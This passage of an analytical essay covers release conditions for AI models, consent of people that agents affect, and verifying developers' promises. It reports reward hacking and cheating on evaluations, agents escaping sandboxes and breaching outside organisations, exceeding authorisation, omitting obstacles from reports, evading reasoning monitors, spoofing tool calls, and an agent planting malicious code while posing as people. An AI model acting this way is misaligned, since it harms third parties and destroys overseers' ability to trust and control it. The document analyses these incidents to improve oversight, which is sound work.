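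The condition also needs a threshold, such as a success rate or a number of violations per thousand tasks. As with a staged release, the developer should set the threshold before seeing the results.

Developers more easily forget to specify how hard the testers must try. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but a model that fails may have done so only because of poor prompts, weak scaffolding or training that made it refuse. A developer can therefore keep a model's measured capability below a threshold by testing less thoroughly. Tests of behaviour can also miss problems, because rare failures seldom appear in a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI looks for these failures with auditor agents, AI systems that alter a task, observe the model's response and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricating records without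 telling the user. Models can also recognise tests. Some that OpenAI studied respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test may make a model look either worse or better behaved than it is.

A release condition should state who decides and what follows from each result. After a failure, the developer could abandon the model, add safeguards, restrict access, or retrain the model and test it again. The condition should also limit retesting, because a model that ought to fail may eventually pass by luck. If such a model has a 10% chance of passing each test, the chance of at least one pass in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

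Unclear test results cause the most trouble. If a developer's promise to test before release doesn't cover them, the developer has to decide what to do when the model is finished and the pressure to release it is greatest.

### Loose promises and company thresholds

A paper's promise of "further safety testing" requires no particular result. A company's safety framework is more specific. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to do AI research). The company publishes its test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a model. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections for the tests of High and Critical biological capabilities.

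| | A paper's "further safety testing" | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the tests | Unspecified | Named kinds of capability |
| Threshold | None | High and Critical levels |
| Effort | Unspecified | The company chooses the tests and lists them in a system card |
| Who decides | The authors | The company |
| If a model reaches the threshold | Unspecified | The company adds safeguards and may still release it |

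Even a detailed framework requires judgement to connect its tests to the harm it is meant to prevent. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Because no test can measure the deaths from an attack that hasn't happened, a company has to choose tasks that stand in for the attack, such as breaking into practice systems, and then judge what success on them implies.

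OpenAI can release a model that reaches the "Critical" level in the last row of the table. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 after concluding that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold in the other two areas. In system card passages that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. The thresholds therefore determine which safeguards a release needs, and the protection they give depends on whether those safeguards work, which has to be tested separately.

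### When the result depends on the scoring

Even a precise number may not show whether a developer has met a condition. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this does not measure how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, even if it finishes each one in minutes.

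METR gave GPT-5.6 more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR recorded how consistently the model finished each one and calculated the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

The difficulty was that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the result in two other ways:

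| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a developer had promised "no release above 24 hours", an exact limit invented here for illustration. The model would pass on METR's usual scoring and fail on the other two. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

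Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to a high estimate.

The developer should name a scoring method in advance, but that would not be enough here, because the interval for the usual method runs from 5 to 40 hours, which includes the 24-hour limit. The rule also has to say whether the best estimate or the whole interval must fall below the limit. If the whole interval must, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on all three scorings, and there is no need to argue about cheating. A model can pass this stricter version when the evidence is good. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42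 minutes, with an upper bound of 5 hours 50 minutes.

The stricter rule can hold back a harmless model because the test is imprecise. METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. If METR was right, the stricter rule would have delayed the model for little benefit.

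It would also have given the developer a reason to pay for the better tests this limit would need. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228 in total, but an estimate near 24 hours still rests on very few tasks.

### Two decisions about Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still called the evidence preliminary.

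OpenAI acted before it was certain. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's account of a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The finding on Astra was only part of the reason, as *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also links the pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment.

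"Cannot rule out" works much like the stricter version of the 24-hour rule, because the developer takes precautions unless tests show that the model is below the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about a serious harm. The uncertain finding contributed to a slowdown. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, and this led to the restrictions on Astra's advanced security functions.

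The tests for Astra's release also covered more than capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, and includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press (2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

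An agent that gives up at the first error message is not much use, but one that never gives up may treat an access restriction as just another error to get around. A developer that tests only whether an agent finishes its tasks will reward the second kind, so a release condition for an agent needs a limit on unauthorised actions as well as a measure of success.

The decision is good evidence that behavioural tests can stop a release even when a company is competing hard for customers. It is weaker evidence of a fixed standard, because Jain described an "extremely high bar" but gave no figure for it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as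 GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The comparison here is with GPT-6, so the new model may still have been much better than GPT-6.1. But without a figure for the release standard, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met it or OpenAI lowered it.

### Harm before release

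A release condition applies only when a developer is about to share something, not while the developer is training a model, testing it or using it internally. In 2026, agents caused serious incidents before release. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the company Hugging Face. Outside groups later investigated the incident. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents had accessed the websites of two US government agencies, though CBS News notes that the information there was public.

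A developer could keep a promise to "release only after testing" and still cause all of these incidents. In the July cases, the tests themselves created the danger, and the affected organisations had not agreed to take part in them.

Internal use carries similar risks, but it also provides evidence that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. The company saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured, paused access, and built new tests and monitoring from those failures before restoring limited access. In another internal case, which a test designer might never have anticipated, an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, as applying to the alerts too.

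In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on internal debates at the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some employees wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

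IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the report names none of the employees, so readers can't judge how well placed they were. OpenAI's system card says that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, which supports part of their account. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that neither company had announced a general halt to releases at that point.

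A company could satisfy any release condition by reserving its most capable models for staff. But a model that had failed its release tests could then still work on the company's own code and have access to its internal systems. Anthropic acknowledged the problem when a spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. As a compromise, a company could let outsiders use its most capable models only through particular business or scientific products, but Business Today reports that researchers warn internal testing and use would remain risky.

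### Conditions that apply earlier

OpenAI extended its requirements to these earlier stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before they move from one stage to the next, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026):

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains models without live internet access. It checks the barriers by having teams of its models try to get out, and if a model does reach the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work.
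2. **Use by employees.** OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with the internet and company systems.
3. **Public release.** OpenAI runs further tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test its most capable models.

This order makes good use of what OpenAI learned in July. Employees get a model only after some testing, and their experience then informs the decision on whether to release it to everyone else. OpenAI also says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. It had reason to want this ability, having paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The company expects that requiring stronger evidence will slow releases, as IT之家's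 *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* also reports.

However, a company that reviews its own models can change how strict the review is by changing its definition of failure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described its aspiration as documentation that amounts to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first task is to examine training and internal use, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

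Anthropic has also set some earlier conditions. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The 14-day wait has a clear trigger and length, but does not itself require any test result. The training delay is vaguer, because Anthropic decides whether its own progress on security is sufficient. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with that progress by January.

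Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on common limits to development, which they would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can measure perplexity without waiting for a model to do something dangerous. But it reflects general skill, so a limit based on it would hold back useful and harmful abilities together. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would apply, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

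A university group that builds agents has the same gap on a smaller scale. Its agent may visit real websites in the first week of experiments, months before anyone considers releasing the code. The group could instead promise to connect the agent to live websites only after it has completed 1,000 simulated tasks without an unauthorised action. That condition would apply before outsiders were exposed to the agent, and meeting it would take little extra work if the simulator already existed.

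The agent would still need supervision after passing such a test. If the tasks are independent, finding no unauthorised actions in 1,000 tasks is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about three per 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 live tasks would produce about 30. The rate could also be higher on real websites, which contain situations the simulator's designers did not anticipate. The group should therefore begin with a small number of live tasks, have someone watch them, and decide beforehand how many unauthorised actions would end the experiment.

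## Consent of the people an agent affects

An agent tested on live websites can come into contact with people who never joined the experiment, even when researchers watch the trial closely. Researchers who study people normally need their informed consent, which means that each person agrees freely after being told what will happen and can withdraw. The bioethicist Samia Hurst explains in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* that participants do researchers a service, so researchers owe them information about the risks, even when those risks are low.

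An ethics board can sometimes waive the consent requirement. Under the Common Rule, the main US rules, the study must pose no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk people meet in daily life. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the study must be impractical to carry out without it. Where appropriate, the researchers must also explain the study to participants afterwards.

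These rules were written with volunteers and patients in mind. A language agent can affect people whose data went into it, people who come across it without choosing to, and people who use it.

### People whose data build an agent

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built an agent to imitate each of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked 99 scripted questions about their life and opinions, along with its own follow-up questions. To run an agent, the researchers put the person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to imitate that person. Participants earned $60 for the interview and a first round of surveys, $30 for a second round, and a bonus of up to $10 in each.

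The second round, two weeks after the first, measured how consistent people were. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, participants repeated 81% of their own answers. The agents matched 69% of the original answers, about 85% of the participants' own rate. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71% of that rate. The interviews helped less with games played for real money, where the agents' errors did not differ significantly in size from those of the simpler agents.

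This accuracy makes the interviews hard to anonymise. In a test on 100 participants, the team removed a random 80% of each transcript, and the agents still scored 79%. So deleting a few sensitive passages would probably not stop an agent from guessing many of a person's opinions.

The researchers spent more than six months working on the consent procedure with Stanford's ethics board. They told participants that:

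- pseudonyms would replace names, but complete anonymity was hard to achieve;
- other researchers might get the agents and data, for academic purposes only;
- future models might infer more from an interview than current ones could;
- the team would tell them about significant changes in the model's capabilities that affected their privacy;
- they could withdraw at any time, and for 25 years the team would try to honour requests to remove their data.

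The warning about future models soon became relevant. For a 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues reran the simulations without needing to interview anyone again, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model.

Withdrawal is simple when an agent is just a transcript in a prompt, because deleting the transcript deletes the agent. But the revision also compares these agents with two models that the team fine-tuned on participants' survey answers. To remove one person's influence from such a model, the team would generally have to retrain it without that person's answers. The consent terms also can't cover everyone in the transcripts, since a participant who describes a divorce also describes a former spouse who hasn't consented.

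In 2024 the team planned two levels of access for other researchers. Academics who signed a usage agreement would get aggregated responses to fixed tasks, such as the surveys in the study. Researchers who wanted to ask individual agents their own questions would have to explain their purpose and the potential harm to participants. If approved, they would send questions through an API, and the interviews would stay with Stanford. The team would log how researchers used both levels.

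By 2026 anyone could download the code and the aggregated results. Academics could apply for participants' de-identified survey answers and each simulation's answers and scores. The revised paper's list of available material doesn't include a service for asking the agents new questions, and the team has not publicly released the interviews or the simulations built from them. This may disappoint other researchers, but it protects the participants, who had been told only that such access was possible.

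Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour. The revised paper states that Stanford holds the data and that the consent terms allow only academic research. The founders therefore can't use the interviews commercially, though the terms don't stop them from using what they learned about building simulations.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates users of coding agents from recordings of their past sessions. Participants read what the researchers collect, who will see it and how long the team will keep it, and then choose which chats to share. Later they read replays and mark each message from their simulated self. The study allows about three minutes for choosing chats, which isn't long to check old sessions for a colleague's name or an employer's code. But participants who have seen their own simulation understand what they agreed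 to far better than if they had only read a description.

### People who meet an agent without choosing to

In 2022 Meta entered an agent called CICERO in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. Meta reported in *Science* that CICERO played 40 games anonymously against 82 people and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. The website's operators cooperated with Meta. CICERO's opponents had chosen a game in which other players might mislead them, and they risked little more than losing. However, they negotiated without knowing which player was a machine.

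Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI agents to post comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers wanted to find out whether the comments could change people's minds. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the team posted more than a thousand comments, and the identities it invented included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

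The software developer Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers used dozens of accounts and read each comment before posting it to keep out harmful content. This review would catch an abusive comment, but a sympathetic message from an invented assault survivor could easily pass.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers emailed them afterwards. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes the email, in which the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025.

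An ethics committee had reviewed the project. A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025), a *Washington Post* reporter, that the project comprised four studies, one of which used chatbots in online forums. The university said that the committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the moderators alleged that the team had later switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to arguments tailored to each person. If so, the committee never assessed the experiment as it was run.

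Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university later said the researchers had decided not to publish their results. That decision removed much of the public benefit they had used to justify the deception.

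The Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners built The AI Scientist, an agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. The team wanted to see how three of the agent's papers would fare in peer review at an ICLR 2025 workshop. Before submitting them, it got approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics board and the cooperation of the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*.

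Reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written but not which ones. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports that one of the three machine-written papers received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's threshold, and that the organisers would probably have accepted it. The team withdrew all three after the reviews, as agreed, so none took a place from a human author. The reviewers still spent time on work that could not appear at the workshop, and *The AI Scientist-v2*, the paper describing the system, acknowledges that checking AI output is slow.

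| | CICERO | Zurich experiment | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who met the agent** | 82 Diplomacy players | Members of a Reddit forum | Workshop reviewers |
| **Did the host agree?** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **What people knew at the time** | Not which player was a machine | Nothing | That some papers were machine-written |
| **Aftermath** | Published in *Science* | Bans, a formal complaint and no publication | Papers withdrawn as agreed, work published in *Nature* |

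Ethics boards had reviewed both the Zurich experiment and Sakana AI's, so ethics review alone doesn't explain why only the Zurich experiment caused outrage. Sakana AI also had the host's permission, and the reviewers knew they might be given AI-generated papers. Getting permission and informing people was easier for Sakana AI because a workshop has a short list of reviewers and an organiser who can write to all of them.

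In all three cases, the researchers at least decided where their agent would meet people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lost that control in July 2026, when it tested several models on simulated computer networks and gave them internet access to download tools. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer, who refused to approve the change.

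AISI had agreed to the test and, as a trusted partner of the model developers, could switch off their filters. Neither the maintainer nor GitHub, the platform where this happened, had agreed to it. GitHub later confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet records, apparently concluding that they were part of the exercise.

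Ordinary research ethics offers people like the maintainer little protection. The Common Rule covers people a researcher collects information about, but AISI was collecting information about models. A team could follow every rule on human participants without considering whom its agent might contact.

### Users who let an agent act for them

Users choose to run an agent, but they can't foresee everything it will do. Someone who asks an agent to plan a trip has agreed to a search for flights, but perhaps not to a non-refundable booking. Developers can require the user's approval before consequential actions, such as spending money, sending a message, deleting files or sharing private data. The scaffolding pauses the action, shows the user what it would do, and carries it out only if the user agrees.

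The description of the action determines whether this approval is informed. A user can judge a request such as "Send this message, with the salary spreadsheet attached, to 43 people?", whereas "Allow the agent to use your email?" provides almost no information. Broad instructions are also a poor basis for inferring consent, as with the OpenAI agent that disabled security alerts.

Approval loses its meaning when an agent asks for it too often. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests a week, and its user would want to refuse only one. Reading each request for ten seconds would take 83 minutes. The user soon learns that "yes" is almost always the right answer and stops reading most requests. If they read one in ten, chosen at random, and approve the rest, the bad action has a 90% chance of getting through. The log will record the user's approval, so the developer can blame someone who had little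 chance of noticing the problem.

A better design has the agent ask less often. It can act freely when the user can easily undo the result or when it stays within limits the user has set in advance, such as spending up to $50 or writing only to existing contacts. It asks about everything else. If this reduces 500 requests to five, the user can read them all. But somebody has to decide beforehand which actions are harmless, and a series of small permitted steps can still add up to something the user would have refused.

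A user can consent only for themselves. Someone who approves a sales email hasn't consented to it on the recipient's behalf. The Zurich researchers approved every comment their accounts posted, but doing so didn't inform the forum's members.

### When nobody knows whom the agent will meet

Researchers can't ask permission from everyone an agent might affect on the open internet, because they can't list in advance who will answer its posts or maintain the software it tries to change. They can keep it in a closed test environment, get permission from the platform, tell people it is a machine, or debrief them afterwards, but each of these replaces only part of individual consent.

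Testing an agent in a closed environment protects strangers best. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators of r/changemyview pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum. No member received a reply from a model. But the people who wrote the posts probably didn't expect them to be used this way, so a closed test can still raise questions about consent to the use of data.

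A copy of a forum also can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers for a replica forum and tell them that some of the other members are machines. Volunteers may argue less earnestly than people defending their own views in public, which would make the results less realistic. That is a real drawback, but it falls on the researchers rather than on strangers.

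Agents that need to use real websites can go through a middle stage between simulation and the open internet. For this stage, Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* recommends monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. Researchers would give agents access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval. Such a list makes consent much easier to seek, because researchers can ask the owner of every site on it.

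AISI has made similar changes. It now plans to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, reports that AISI had tightened access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and resumed most of its evaluations.

When a study needs a real platform, getting the host's permission can help protect members, because the host can warn them, restrict where an agent posts, and remove it if something goes wrong. But the host's interests may differ from its members'. A company might refuse a study that could embarrass it, or accept one that its members would hate. On Reddit, researchers should ask both the company and the forum's volunteer moderators, who know the members better. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert,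 Zimmer and Matias condemn the Zurich experiment as unethical but defend experiments that researchers conduct openly.

Disclosure lets people decide whether to deal with a machine. It causes little difficulty when the agent only has to complete a task, since a maintainer can review a labelled code change just as well as an unlabelled one. It can distort a study of persuasion, because people may discount an argument once they know a machine wrote it. Sakana AI's approach is a reasonable compromise, though on a forum the same notice might make members suspect one another for months.

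Researchers shouldn't rely on an agent to disclose that it is an AI. In AISI's tests, an agent posed as several people, and after GitHub suspended the accounts, the agent appealed while posing as a human, according to Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet*. Researchers should create the agent's account themselves, put the AI label where the agent can't edit it, and block the agent from opening other accounts.

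Debriefing comes too late to count as consent, but it lets people reconsider what they read and ask the researchers to delete their data. Researchers must also know whom to contact. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had interacted with, but somebody who read a fake comment without replying would be much harder to find. A team should therefore log every person and account its agent contacts, and decide before the experiment who will write to them.

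How much consent an experiment needs depends on what its agent does. An agent that only reads public pages affects almost nobody, but one that posts, sends messages or submits code uses other people's time and relies on their trust. For such an agent, the host's permission, a clear label and a debriefing together come reasonably close to consent. These measures would not have excused the invented assault survivor, because a clear label would have ended the deception and a host can't agree to be deceived on a member's behalf.

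If an agent contacts people its operators never meant it to reach, nobody will have asked the host for permission or warned those people, so only technical limits on where the agent can go protect them. AISI wrote that it had not expected its agents to use internet access to target real people. Its tests were unusual in that filters were off and some tasks were misconfigured, so the rate of ten runs in 122 may not apply elsewhere. But after July 2026, a team that gives a capable agent unrestricted internet access can no longer call such contact unforeseeable.

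## Checking whether a release condition was kept

The public knows how many of AISI's test runs went wrong because AISI counted them and published the number. GitHub and the maintainer could have described only what happened to them. Readers of a release condition often depend in the same way on whoever made it. Verifying a condition means checking whether it was met, using evidence that the promiser does not control. This is much easier when the promised conduct happens in public.

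### What an outsider can see

| Kind of promise | Example | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public act** | "We will publish a model card with the model" | Whether the card appeared, and when | Whether the card is accurate |
| **Private act that leaves records** | "We will test the agent" or "We will vet every applicant" | Test logs or application files, if the developer shares them | Whether the records are complete |
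| **Private omission** | "We will not share the weights" or "We will not use the agent internally" | A breach that becomes public | A breach that nobody reports |

Anyone with internet access can check whether a company has published a promised document. Fortune's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* reports that in 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 did not need a card because it was not a "frontier" model, so the only dispute was over whether OpenAI was obliged to publish one.

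A company can also change a promise after making it. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to define ASL-4, a level in its safety framework, by the time it reached the level below, ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the old and current policies and found that the current one lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had promised for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The main version history did not flag the change, though a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Obsolete could make the comparison because Anthropic had kept the old versions online. A promise on a project's website is easier to revise quietly than one in a published paper, so readers would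 do well to save a dated copy of the page.

Private acts such as tests and background checks normally leave evidence, but an omission may leave none. A promise not to share weights covers every copy of the file and every employee at all times. Although a single leak would disprove it, no length of time without a known leak can prove that it was kept. The public leak of LLaMA was obvious to Meta, but Meta might never have found out if an approved researcher had privately given the file to a friend. Internal use is even harder to detect because nobody outside the company receives anything.

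A developer can make a promise not to do something easier to check by adopting a procedure that leaves records. For example, a laboratory that has promised not to share its model's weights could keep them on one server and require two people to approve each download. An auditor could then compare the downloads with the approvals. This would cover the copy on that server, but not copies made before the rule began.

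### What records can and cannot prove

Logs are the obvious evidence that a laboratory tested an agent or kept it away from certain systems, but the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is a reason for caution about relying on them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board. They estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained spoofed tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot.

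Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because resets had erased it. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out. A laboratory that wants to use its logs as evidence should therefore store them where the agent can't write to them.

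To test whether their records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The method works whenever two systems record the same events separately. For example, an auditor could compare a laboratory's list of approved users with the accounts that sent requests.

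An auditor can check a promise to vet applicants by sampling their files. Suppose a developer has approved 200 applicants and skipped the checks for ten of them. An auditor who draws 20 files at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and a 97% chance with 60 files. The auditor needs the full list of applicants and must choose the files, because the developer could leave out the unchecked applicants. Sampling doesn't suit a promise that nobody copied a file, because there is no equivalent list to sample.

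Employees can fill some of these gaps, since they may know that a colleague used a model informally or that a test ended early. They can also be mistaken, and they may lose their jobs for speaking up. OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, silence from OpenAI's staff is poor evidence that nothing is wrong, whoever is right about the dismissals.

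Cryptographic records can show whether someone has changed a document. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. A laboratory could publish the hash of its test plan before testing and the plan itself afterwards. Readers could then recompute the hash to confirm that the laboratory hadn't changed the threshold in the plan after seeing the results.

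A matching hash does not prove that the laboratory followed the plan. The laboratory could also have published the hashes of ten plans with different thresholds and later revealed only the one that its model passed, so it should publicly commit to a single plan. Hashes can also protect logs if each entry includes the hash of the previous one and an outsider regularly receives the latest hash. Anyone who later deletes an entry breaks the chain. But an event that was never logged leaves the chain intact, so this method can't confirm that the laboratory refrained from doing something.

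### When nobody polices the authors

Medical researchers have tested whether authors share data as promised when no one enforces the promise. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* examined a random sample of 157 research articles from 2009 to 2015. In 50 of them, the authors had indicated that their raw data were available, most often on request. The researchers emailed 38 authors. Sixteen replied, and six (16%) of the 38 sent data. The researchers could not verify that one of the six datasets matched its article.

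The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 30%. The team counted silence as a refusal, though some authors may have missed the email. The reason for the silence makes little difference to a reader who needs the data.

Three of the 50 statements resembled release conditions. In two, the authors offered their data once they had completed and published all their planned analyses. In the third, the authors offered theirs after three years under a contract. An outsider can check whether three years have passed, but not whether all the planned analyses are finished.

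The result is only a rough guide to how authors treat release conditions. The low sharing rate is no evidence that authors fail to hold things back, because a researcher who forgets a promise to share breaks it, while forgotten weights probably stay private. The rate is more relevant to promises that take continuing work, such as answering applications or running further tests, because these also take time an author could spend on the next project. Machine learning authors might share more readily, since medical data raise privacy problems that most agent code does not.

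The same method would work for many promises in machine learning papers. Researchers could collect papers containing the phrase "we will release", wait a year and look for the files. Where authors promised gated access, a qualified researcher could apply and record what happened. Nishi and colleagues compared documents in a similar way in their study of ICLR resubmissions, but they followed up reviewers' concerns rather than authors' promises.

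### Scoring companies from public evidence

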